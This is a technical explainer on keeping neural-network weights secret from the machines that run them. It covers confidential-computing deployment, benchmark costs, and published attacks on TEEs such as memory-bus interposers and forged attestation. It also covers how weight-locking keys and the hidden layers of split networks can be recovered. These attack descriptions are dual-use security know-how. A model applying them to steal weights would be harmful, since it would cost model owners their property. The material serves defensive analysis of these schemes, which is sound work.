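MPC is most practical when the owner can choose two independent data centres with a fast connection between them. A hospital that runs the network on its own computer can hold only one of the shares. The other must stay with the owner or with a company the owner trusts, so the hospital needs a connection for every scan. To work offline, the hospital needs the complete weights on its own machine, with hardware that can decrypt and use them without letting the hospital read them.

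## Running the whole network inside protected hardware

An owner can keep the weights from the host by running the network inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the host's machine that even the host's administrators are not supposed to be able to read. The owner sends the weights encrypted, and the machine decrypts them once, inside the TEE, so it doesn't have to compute on ciphertexts. Recent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) can be part of the TEE, so a whole language model can now run inside one.

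### One deployment, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, describes how to run a model on a machine whose operator must not see it. If the radiology firm used this design for a hospital with its own server, it would work like this:

1. The firm encrypts the weights with a random key. It encrypts that key with another one, which never leaves the firm's key server, and sends the hospital the encrypted weights.
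2. The firm and the hospital agree on a loader, a program that decrypts a model and runs it. The loader contains no secrets, so both sides can read its code and check that it doesn't leak weights or scans.
3. The hospital starts the loader in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough for a whole operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and computes a hash of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
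4. The loader creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement that contains the hash and the public key, and the GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
5. The firm's key server checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the approved loader. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key and sends it back.
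6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
7. The hospital sends in scans and gets diagnoses back. The weights stay in the GPU's memory until the virtual machine shuts down.

The hospital needs a connection to the firm only when it starts the virtual machine. With fully homomorphic encryption, the firm would have to decrypt every diagnosis.

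The weights have different protection at each stage:

| Where the weights are | What keeps the host from reading them |
|---|---|
| On the hospital's disk | The firm's encryption |
| In the main processor's memory | Encryption with a key that the operating system never has |
| On the way to the GPU | Encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU |
| In the GPU's own memory | No encryption, but the GPU blocks outside access |

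*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in the GPU's memory too, but the encrypted connections it lists run only into the GPU and between GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an accelerator that decrypts the data and keeps it in private memory, which is consistent with the warning in *CloakLM* about hardware probes.

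The hospital can still see how large the encrypted file is, which loader is running, how much data goes in and out, and when the GPU is busy. It can switch the machine off. It can also keep a copy of the encrypted file in case someone later breaks the cipher or steals the firm's key.

The location of the key server matters as much as the chip. If the firm rents both the key server and the GPU from one cloud company, that company could use the key server to decrypt the weights. So could anyone who takes over the firm's administrator account and changes the rules for releasing keys. A key server on the firm's own premises avoids this, but the firm itself must then protect the keys and check the attestation statements correctly. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels in effect require the key to stay inside the TEE from the moment it is created.

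The firm also has to stop approving old loaders. Suppose it finds a flaw in one version and ships a corrected one, but the key server still accepts the old version's hash. The hospital can then start the old version, receive the key, and use the flaw to copy the weights. Running the loader in debug mode is just as dangerous, because debugging tools can read its memory.

### Measured costs in data centres

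Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran language models on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protection switched on and then off. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only performance. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a rented cloud server with one H100, a GPU from Nvidia's previous generation. Both teams used TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines.

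| Study | Model and hardware | Loss in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B on one B200, stock software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B on one B200, modified software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s, modified software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, modified software | About 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B on one H100 | 15.0% |
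| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 | 17.5% |

The arithmetic takes almost no extra time, because the GPU calculates with unencrypted numbers. The delay comes from messages that enter or leave the GPU, including the commands that tell it what to calculate next. On a B200, sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each step, in which it wrote one token for every user in the group. The extra time per step was therefore about

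185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.3 ms

With eight users in the group, this lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, so the model wrote a third fewer tokens per second. But the added 2.3 milliseconds stay roughly the same when more users share a step. If a larger group made the unprotected step four times as long, the loss in tokens per second would fall to about 11%.

Software can also bundle the commands. In a test program with 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the commands one by one, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a single bundle.

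The loss of 34–39% had a different cause. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the main processor is still copying out the previous one. With protection on, the stock version of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, waited for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, and the loss almost disappeared.

With the full repair, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% at every load tested, from one to 32 simultaneous requests. This model is larger than the one that had lost 34–39%. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the typical loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

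A model divided among several GPUs slows down further because the intermediate results the GPUs exchange are encrypted. This encryption reduced the speed of the connection by 10% to 18%. The effect on the whole computation depends on how much of its time the model spends exchanging data. If it spends 20% of its time on exchanges and the connection loses 11% of its speed, each exchange takes about 12% longer, and the whole computation takes about 2.5% longer.

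These exchanges matter less when answers are long. The GPUs exchange results for all of a prompt's tokens at once while the model reads it, but for only one new token per user at a time while the model writes. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its speed when its answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048 tokens long. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, and repeated runs with the longer answers gave the loss of about 3% shown in the table. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved that loss and kept 94% of the speed.

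The H100 results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% but divide by the slower, protected speed. Dividing by the normal speed gives the 15.0% and 17.5% in the table. They don't name the serving software or trace where the time went, so we can't tell from their results whether the H100 is inherently slower in protected mode or only needed the modifications that helped the B200.

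Wang and colleagues also found that protection made users wait 21.8% longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B. We can learn little from these figures about near-real-time use, because the test overloaded the server. It sent Mistral-7B ten requests a second, while in a separate test the unprotected server completed only 1.54 a second. Even without protection, the average wait was more than four and a half minutes, so most of it must have been queueing.

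In the B200 study, with 64 simultaneous requests and the slow stock software, protection increased the wait for Qwen3-8B's first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds and the time for each later token from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. The later tokens still arrive about 30 times as fast as a person reads, but a 409-millisecond wait for the first could be too long for a voice assistant or a machine that has to react immediately.

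Protection also slows startup. In one test, it cut the speed of copying data to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes a second, and in another the protected connection reached about 10. Copying a 16-gigabyte model with eight billion weights would therefore take between 1.6 and 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. Attestation adds more time, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. These delays hardly matter for a server that runs all day.

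### Phones and small devices

A phone's TEE has much less room. In 2019, VanNostrand and colleagues reported that OP-TEE, open-source software for Arm's TrustZone, limited each protected program to about 7 megabytes of secure memory. MobileNet-v2, an image classifier designed for phones, needed 630 megabytes.

The team proposed that the TEE load one layer at a time. It would decrypt the layer's weights, run the layer, and discard the weights before loading the next. Every layer would still run inside the TEE, but the TEE would have to decrypt the weights again for every query, which a data-centre TEE avoids.

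They estimated the cost for LeNet, a small classifier for handwritten digits, using timings from a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Without protection, LeNet took 8.23 milliseconds per picture. Entering and leaving the TEE for each of its 11 layers would add 1.65 milliseconds, and decrypting its 191,790 bytes would add 31.4. The total of 41 milliseconds would allow 24 pictures a second, slightly too few for a camera that takes 30.

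This estimate may be far too high, because the team measured 163.7 nanoseconds per block of data but multiplied that figure by the number of bytes. If a block is 16 bytes, as in AES, decryption would take only about two milliseconds, and the device could process more than 80 pictures a second. LeNet is tiny, though, and a larger network would take longer to decrypt.

The 7-megabyte limit was a software setting that VanNostrand and colleagues thought developers could probably change. *TZ-LLM*, the 2025 system for protecting language models on phones, is designed for much larger networks. The 2019 design ran everything on the phone's main processor. The phone's faster AI chip is a further obstacle if it is outside the TEE, because the developer must then either leave it unused or let some of the computation leave protected memory.

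### Attacks by a host that can open the server

A hospital that owns its server can open the case and attach equipment. Confidential computing is supposed to keep out whoever runs the machine, but chip makers have generally not promised protection against physical attacks.

In 2025, two research groups published three attacks that used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The attacks affected Intel's SGX, a TEE for individual programs, and two TEEs for virtual machines, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), a post by the test equipment maker Keysight, puts the cost of the devices for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that device costs less than 50 euros.

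Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks as specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use an older type of memory, DDR4. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to current servers with DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (2026). They estimate that a hobbyist could build the equipment for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

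*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) presents a newer attack on DDR5 servers, using parts that cost $159. The attacker needs one brief visit to the machine and can then do everything in software.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
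| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Some contents of encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Secret keys, including Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, private memory and false attestation |

Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to Intel's switch to simpler encryption with fewer checks for data tampering. Intel made the switch to protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers. Its earlier SGX chips for personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes.

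For a model's owner, false attestation is worse than a leak from one virtual machine. With a stolen attestation key, the hospital could sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine TEE. The firm's key server would accept the signature and release the decryption key, and the firm's log would show nothing unusual. The hospital could then decrypt the weights on a machine with no protection.

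Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain. They used their stolen key to pass Intel's attestation and presented a GPU report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's. They then ran language-model software outside any TEE, though outsiders who checked it would have believed it was protected. They didn't steal a commercial model's weights, but researchers have extracted weights from a TEE in another way. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered them from patterns in encrypted data.

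Some attacks need no equipment. *Mior* (2026) describes how the software that manages virtual machines on an AMD server can read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP, or produce valid attestation statements for false claims. *SKYFALL* uses traces that protected programs leave in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Both attacks require control of the server's system software, which a host has by definition.

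An attacker can also redirect an attested connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine without the other side noticing, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A key server that checks which software is running but not which machine it is running on could be vulnerable to the same attack.

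### Vendor responses and who the host is

Chip makers have treated software and physical attacks differently. AMD listed the SKYFALL flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities. But AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not fix TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't fix the memory encryption in existing processors, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible.

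AMD leaves part of the defence against side channels to software developers. In *TDXRay* (2026), a response to another paper on side channels, AMD denies that the paper reports new vulnerabilities in its products and recommends that developers write programs whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

Owners have begun to respond by restricting which machines they trust. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a TEE is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. They advise that TEE users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

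This advice can work if the host is a large cloud company. Its customers would leave if it attacked their virtual machines, and it can keep most of its staff away from the hardware. Some risk remains. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician might install a device, someone might tamper with a server during delivery, or the authorities might demand access.

The advice doesn't help the radiology firm, because the hospital controls the server's room. A locked rack keeps out visitors, but the hospital has the key. The firm could seal the server and inspect it regularly, but it would then depend on its contract and on the chance of noticing a broken seal.

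The equipment is also cheap compared with what a host could gain. A host that avoided even the lowest annual fee for Face++'s offline licence, $50,000, would recover the equipment's $159 cost in a little over a day. Skilled labour would cost much more than the parts, but according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers said they were publishing their designs and software, which reduces the work for others.

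A TEE may still be a good deterrent against a host that has a reputation to lose and only wants to avoid a modest licence fee. Breaking into it takes specialist work and leaves the host no innocent explanation if someone finds out. A TEE would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

### What firms deploy and propose

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three places where an owner could run a confidential model: a cloud company's servers, an "edge" provider's servers close to the users, and the customer's own premises. The edge servers would reduce network delay for real-time applications. They present a design and advise anyone who builds such a system to audit it through security reviews and simulated attacks.

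*AI Security Priorities* describes joint efforts by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to use confidential computing for models that serve customers. It still finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products, with problems such as managing keys at scale and investigating faults, which is difficult because the protection hides the model's memory from engineers as well as attackers.

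A closed model on a customer's own server is the commercial version of the hospital example. In April 2025, Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on customers' own Nvidia Blackwell systems, with Nvidia's confidential computing. Such products appeal to banks and government agencies that can't send their data out, but they also give the customer physical access to the server that runs the model.

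*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger device, called a secure weight module, for the most valuable models. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside a sealed case that detects tampering. Today's TEEs depend on dozens of components, including an operating system and drivers, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no general-purpose software. It would accept only a few fixed commands, such as running the model on an input, and none of them would output a weight.

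Inside the chip, one area of memory would hold the weights and could be written only once. Another would hold inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed circuits would connect the two so that no program could copy weights into the output area. A separate monitor would check that the chip carried out only permitted operations.

Banks already use sealed devices to protect encryption keys, but those devices do simple calculations on small secrets. A secure weight module would need the power of a full GPU and a way to install updates without weakening the seal. The proposal suggests a target of less than 10% loss in speed. It cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and predicts that the complete module is several years away.

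Even if the module were perfectly secure, an attacker could train an imitation on its answers. The proposal therefore suggests returning only the most likely words without their exact probabilities, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. For many uses, it is an open question how well these limits would work. A hospital, for example, needs the correct diagnosis for every scan, so the firm can't add much noise to the diagnoses.

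### Which premises of the cost argument change

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt the weights once, an option that is not covered by the premise that an owner must either decrypt them for every query or compute on ciphertexts. The B200 results show that in a data centre, a GPU inside such a TEE can answer queries at nearly full speed.

The claim that the delay grows with the number of weights also fails there. A larger model takes longer to load, but the extra time per answer depends on how many commands the GPU receives and how much data it exchanges with other GPUs. The 2020 argument concerned small image classifiers, which send few commands. The CIFAR-10 classifier from the *Deep-Lock* tests has six layers with weights. If each layer needed five commands, protection would add

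30 × 12.25 µs ≈ 0.4 ms

per picture, or about 1% of the 33 milliseconds between camera pictures. This is a rough estimate, because both GPU studies tested only language models, and few cars or phones contain a data-centre GPU.

The argument is still reasonable for a device whose secure memory is too small for the network or whose accelerator is outside the TEE. On such a device, the owner may have to choose between a slow network and an exposed one.

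The host still controls the machine, which is a bigger problem for TEEs than speed. But the physical attacks are not a reason to prefer partial protection. An owner who puts only a few layers in a TEE relies on the same chip and attestation keys, so a host that can break the TEE gets those layers too.

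## Locking or hiding only part of the network

A phone or a factory controller often can't run a whole network inside protected memory, but the network's owner may still be able to protect a small part of the network. The owner can lock the signs of some neurons, change a few dozen weights, or keep a few layers inside a TEE. The host can read everything else, so the protection works only if the readable part is of little use without the secret part.

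### One key bit per neuron

The 2020 locking scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues is called HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network. It gives each locked neuron a secret bit, K. The neuron computes its weighted sum as usual, and the hardware then applies the bit:

z = (−1)ᴷ × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

A bit of 0 leaves the sum alone, and a bit of 1 flips its sign. The neuron from the earlier examples has a sum of 1.4 for the inputs 2.0 and 0.5:

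- If K = 0, z is 1.4 and the neuron outputs 1.4.
- If K = 1, z is −1.4 and ReLU turns the output into 0.

For the inputs 0.5 and 2.0, the sum is −0.7, so the neuron outputs 0 if K = 0 and 0.7 if K = 1. The wrong bit swaps which inputs produce a positive output and which produce 0.

The owner chooses the key before training, and training fits the weights to it. If this neuron's bit is 1, training could produce the weights −0.8 and 0.6 and the bias −0.1. The sum for the first pair of inputs is then −1.4, and the chip flips it to 1.4. The stored numbers look ordinary. The chip holds the key in protected storage, so someone who downloads the numbers doesn't know which sums to flip.

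Without the key, accuracy fell by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points across the networks and picture collections that Chakraborty and colleagues tested.

### Conflicting figures on fine-tuning

Published accounts disagree about how much accuracy an attacker can recover by fine-tuning an HPNN network on 10% of the training data. Alam and colleagues, citing the 2020 paper, give accuracies of 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Lederer and colleagues cite the same paper but write that fine-tuning restores accuracy to "4-11% of the original accuracy".

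The second figure is almost certainly a slip. Both collections have ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. If the locked networks were guessing after losing 73 to 80 points, they originally scored about 83% to 90%. Taken literally, 4–11% of the original score is at most 9.9%, which would mean the networks were no better than guessing even after training on thousands of correctly labelled pictures.

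Lederer and colleagues probably left out the word "within". Later in the same paragraph, they write that an attack on a different scheme restores accuracy "to within 5-15% of the original one". If the HPNN figure also describes a gap, the fine-tuned networks' accuracy was 4 to 11 points below that of the originals, somewhere between 72% and 86%. Both figures that Alam and colleagues give fall in that range.

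The abstract of the 2020 paper nevertheless calls HPNN robust against fine-tuning. That makes sense if "robust" means that the locked weights give an attacker no head start, which fits Li and colleagues' point that fine-tuning takes more computation. The attacker ends up with a fairly good classifier, but its accuracy comes from the attacker's own data and computation.

A network locked with *Deep-Lock* stayed at chance accuracy after the same attack, but the two schemes protected different networks. Even without protection, the CIFAR-10 classifier in the *Deep-Lock* tests scored 77.78%, slightly less than the fine-tuned pirate copy of the HPNN network.

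### Recovering the HPNN key from a working device

Li and colleagues found a way to get the key without opening the chip. Their attacker has the published file and a licensed device that returns the network's full list of scores for any query.

The attack uses inputs for which a neuron's sum is exactly zero. For the example neuron, one such input is (0.25, 0.5):

0.8 × 0.25 + (−0.6) × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0

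Flipping the sign of zero changes nothing, so the attacker can find this point, where the sum is 0, from the file without knowing the neuron's bit, K. Raising the first input by 0.1 makes the sum 0.08. If K = 0, the neuron now outputs 0.08, and if K = 1, it still outputs 0. The attacker sends the original point and the changed one to the device. If the answers differ, the bit is 0. If they don't, the attacker lowers the first input instead, and a change in the answer means the bit is 1.

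A real network has many neurons, so the attacker works through it one layer at a time:

1. The attacker moves along a random line through the possible inputs until the neuron's sum changes sign, then narrows down the point where it is zero.
2. From there, the attacker calculates a direction that changes this neuron's sum but no other sum in the same layer, and queries the device on both sides.
3. Sometimes no such direction exists, for example because an earlier layer has fewer neurons. The attacker then treats each unknown bit as an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and trains only these numbers until the network's answers match the device's.
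4. To check the layer, the attacker uses the recovered bits to predict where neurons in the next layer should switch on or off. If the device's answers don't change there, the attacker flips the least certain bits and checks again.

Li and colleagues tried this on four networks with three key lengths each and recovered every bit in all 12 tests. The table shows the longest key for each network.

| Network and task | Key bits | Accuracy with the key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Queries needed | Time |
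|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 s |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 min |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 112 min |

Each extra key bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to guess, but on the smallest network it added only three queries to this attack. Even the 122,744 queries for ResNet-18 would take 68 minutes on a device that classifies 30 pictures a second.

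The two larger networks also worked almost perfectly with wrong keys. Li and colleagues locked at most 196 neurons in each, probably too few to matter in networks of that size. The large accuracy drops in the 2020 paper therefore depend on how much of the network the owner locks.

Any licensed customer could carry out this attack. A device that returned only a label instead of the scores would make the attack harder, but the tests don't cover that case. The attacker also needs readable weights to calculate where the sums are zero. Encrypting every weight would prevent this, but HPNN leaves all the weights readable by design.

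### Changing only the most influential weights

*AdvParams*, by Xue and colleagues, locks a network after training by damaging a few of its weights. It works as follows:

1. The owner takes 300 labelled pictures and picks some of the layers at random.
2. For one of these layers, the owner computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient shows how much a small change to each weight would raise the loss.
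3. The owner changes the most influential weight by 7% of the distance between the layer's smallest and largest weights, in the direction that makes the answers worse. A limit keeps the new value within the layer's normal range, so it doesn't stand out.
4. The owner repeats this, moving on to other layers if necessary, until the loss passes a set threshold.
5. The positions of the changed weights and the amounts of the changes form the key. An authorised user subtracts the changes to restore the network.

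Suppose the example neuron belongs to a layer with weights between −1 and 1, and the network needs a high output from it to recognize a picture of a shirt. The neuron's inputs are 2.0 and 0.5, so changing the first weight affects the output four times as much as changing the second by the same amount. The owner lowers the first weight from 0.8 to 0.66, a change of 7% of the layer's weight range, and the output falls from 1.4 to 1.12. The owner records the change in the key as "first weight, −0.14".

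Xue and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers. In the fine-tuning attack, the attacker trained the locked network on 10% of the test pictures for 100 passes. In the adaptive attack, the attacker followed the published locking steps to guess which weights the owner had changed, then reversed the changes.

| Task | Weights | Weights changed | Original accuracy | Locked | After fine-tuning | After the adaptive attack |
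|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 329,677 | 23 | 91.01% | 10.36% | 51.14% | 56.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 850,864 | 47 | 92.02% | 10.86% | 43.80% | 62.03% |
| Traffic signs | 23,398,080 | 48 | 94.85% | 6.94% | 61.66% | 63.92% |

The 23 changed weights and the often-quoted share of 0.000205% come from different networks, so the earlier estimate of 11 million weights and eight milliseconds of decryption, which was based on both, was wrong. At the same speed of 5.6 gigabytes a second, a server would take 0.2 milliseconds to decrypt all the weights in the smallest of the three networks, 0.6 milliseconds for the second and 17 for the largest.

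Because accuracy stays low under both attacks, Xue and colleagues conclude that the method withstands them. However, the adaptive attack recovered 57% to 65% of the accuracy that the lock had removed, without retraining. It probably didn't recover the rest because damage to some weights changes the gradients of others, which leads the attacker to some wrong positions. An attacker could then fine-tune the partly repaired network, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

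The fine-tuning test also ended early. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 44.02% to 51.14% in the last ten passes and showed no sign of levelling off. The attacker had only about 1,000 pictures for this task, while an attacker with 10% of the training set would have 6,000. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the HPNN figures.

Changing weights in only the first layer of the traffic-sign network cut its accuracy to 12.64%, while changing weights in any other single layer had hardly any effect. An attacker who knew this could try to repair only the first of the eight layers.

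Giving each customer a separate key could also let customers restore the network by colluding, although Xue and colleagues don't test this. If the owner damages different weights in each of three hospitals' copies, at least two copies will still have the original value at almost every position. The hospitals could compare their files and keep the majority value for each weight, restoring the network without a key. Damaging the same positions by different amounts would prevent this vote, but it would also show colluding customers exactly where the changes are.

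### What low accuracy without the key proves

An accuracy of 10% without the key doesn't prove that the weights are protected. Suppose an owner adds 1,000 to the bias for "airplane" in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The network then classifies every picture as an airplane and scores 10%, about as low as the locked networks above. But the owner has changed only one number, and anyone who looks at the ten biases in that layer can see which one.

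In the tests by Li and colleagues, the small network had 7.5% accuracy with wrong keys, yet the attack recovered its full key in about a third of a second. Low accuracy means that someone can't use the file as it is, which may stop a careless user, but it doesn't measure how much work it takes to repair the file.

To find out whether the locked weights help an attacker, researchers can give two attackers the same data. One fine-tunes the locked network, and the other trains a new network with the same architecture from random weights. The difference between their results is the value of the locked file:

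advantage = accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after training from scratch

With invented numbers for two locks on the same classifier, the comparison might look like this:

| Lock | Attacker's data | Accuracy without the key | After fine-tuning | After training from scratch | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 pictures | 10% | 79% | 79% | 0 points |
| B | 1,000 pictures | 10% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

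The file with lock B greatly reduces the data an attacker needs, while the file with lock A doesn't help an attacker who has 5,000 pictures. Comparing only the accuracies after fine-tuning misses this difference and makes lock B look stronger.

No lock can stop an attacker from deleting the weights and training a new network, so the attacker can get the accuracy of the locked weights or of the new network, whichever is higher. For *Deep-Lock*, the new network's accuracy is probably higher, and it might be similar to the 78.53% reported for HPNN. Comparing *Deep-Lock*'s 10% with HPNN's 78.53% therefore doesn't prove that *Deep-Lock* hides the weights better.

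Neither *Deep-Lock* nor *AdvParams* reports the accuracy an attacker would get by training a network from scratch on the same data. For *AdvParams* on Fashion-MNIST, a new network trained on the same 1,000 pictures might well score more than 51%. The fine-tuning result would then reflect the attacker's training settings more than the lock.

A fair comparison has to choose suitable settings for each attacker, because the best learning rate for repairing a network may be a poor one for training a new network. It should also cover several amounts of data, because a locked file might save a lot of work for an attacker with 500 pictures but be useless to one with 50,000. If a similar public network exists, the attacker training a new network should be allowed to start from it, as a real attacker would.

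Papers usually assume, by convention, that the attacker has at most 10% of the training data. *PHANTOM*, which adds small decoy layers and uses keys to select the correct path through them, also uses this limit. A hospital might have far more data, because it could run 50,000 archived scans through its licensed copy of the radiology network and use the outputs as labels. These labels would help both an attacker with the locked file and one without it, so comparing the two would still measure what the file adds.

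An advantage of zero shows only that a lock resists attacks that retrain the network. HPNN apparently gave attackers no advantage in fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues still recovered its key. A lock has to resist both retraining and key recovery before an owner can treat the published weights as hidden.

### Newer locks

Later locks differ mainly in what serves as the key. *CoreLocker* (2024) uses a small subset of the network's weights, which are removed from the public file and given to authorised users. The owner can choose how well the network works without these weights, so the public file can serve as a free trial version. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on the gap in performance between the full and reduced networks. These bounds apply to the reduced network as it stands and don't cover how easily someone could retrain it.

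*Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining* (Sutton, 2025) directly edits the weights of a finished vision model so that it works fully only with a secret trigger. An owner can therefore lock a model without access to its training data. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a trigger tied to particular hardware. The network gives correct answers only when the trigger is present, which reverses the idea of a trigger watermark.

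If the software adds the same trigger to every picture, a host that can read the memory where this happens can recover the trigger by subtracting the original picture from the altered one. The host can then use the trigger on any machine. So the hardware has to protect the altered input as well as the stored trigger.

*A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of IP in NN Models* (2026) ties a network to one production machine. Like *RBNN*, it uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which relies on a chip's tiny manufacturing differences. The network tells cats from dogs on the right machine but mislabels them on a cloned one.

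The research centre SCCH describes fine-tuning attacks on partially encrypted networks as "a major threat". In their 2023 survey, Lederer and colleagues found that outside researchers had not examined most access-control schemes, and concluded that nobody could yet accurately estimate how much effort an attacker would need. A year later, the attack by Li and colleagues broke one of the best-known schemes.

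### Splitting a network between a TEE and an ordinary processor

Instead of locking a few weights, an owner can run some of the computation in a TEE and the rest on a faster, unprotected processor. Most of a network's computation is multiplication, so the split saves time only if the unprotected processor does at least some of the multiplication.

*ShadowNet* (2020) disguises the weights of the multiplication layers before it hands them over. The TEE keeps the information needed to correct the results and also handles functions such as ReLU. A simplified version with the example neuron works like this:

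1. The owner multiplies the weights 0.8 and −0.6 by a secret factor of 5 and stores 4 and −3 outside the TEE.
2. The ordinary processor multiplies these by the inputs: 4 × 2.0 + (−3) × 0.5 = 6.5.
3. The TEE divides by 5 to get 1.3, adds the bias of 0.1 and applies ReLU, which gives the correct output of 1.4.

*ShadowNet* made inference take 61% to 221% longer. A network that normally needs 20 milliseconds per picture would need 32 to 64 milliseconds, so even in the best case it would only just keep up with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

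Part of the delay comes from switching between the TEE and the ordinary processor at every layer. In the Raspberry Pi estimate by VanNostrand and colleagues, entering and leaving the TEE took about 0.15 milliseconds per layer. At that rate, switching alone would take about 7.5 milliseconds per picture in a 50-layer network.

*SOTER* (2022) keeps some operations inside the TEE and sends others out with disguised weights. It also checks the returned results, because the host could tamper with them on the outside processor. *Amulet* (December 2025) reduces the switching further. The TEE disguises the whole network once and stores it in ordinary memory, where an ordinary graphics processor can run it from start to finish. The TEE only prepares the input and interprets the output. The host has a complete copy of the disguised network, so the protection depends on the host being unable to undo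 the disguise.

### Rebuilding the hidden part

The secret factor in the simplified example hides very little. The stored weights 4 and −3 have the same ratio as 0.8 and −0.6, so an attacker knows the neuron's weights except for their scale. The attacker can also use a public network to find the scale.

Suppose the owner started from a public network in which this neuron had the weights 0.78 and −0.61, and fine-tuning changed them only slightly. The attacker looks for the factor that brings the public weights closest to 4 and −3:

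(4 × 0.78 + 3 × 0.61) ÷ (0.78² + 0.61²) ≈ 5.05

Dividing the stored weights by 5.05 gives about 0.79 and −0.59, within about 1% of the secret values. Reordering the neurons would not prevent this recovery if each disguised neuron still resembled its public counterpart more than any other public neuron. A good disguise therefore has to hide the direction of each neuron's weights, as well as their scale and the order of the neurons.

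*No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) tested a more general attack on split networks. The attacker copies the exposed layers, fills the gaps with layers from a public network, and trains the combined network on answers from the device. The paper examined designs that hid early layers, late layers, intermediate layers, the largest weights, or the nonlinear functions. None of them protected the network as well as putting all of it in a TEE.

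An attacker can sometimes calculate the hidden weights exactly. Suppose the example neuron runs inside the TEE, but the ordinary processor supplies its inputs and receives its outputs without any disguise. The host sends three pairs of inputs:

- (0, 0) returns 0.1, which is the bias.
- (1, 0) returns 0.9, so the first weight is 0.8.
- (1, 1) returns 0.3, so the second weight is −0.6.

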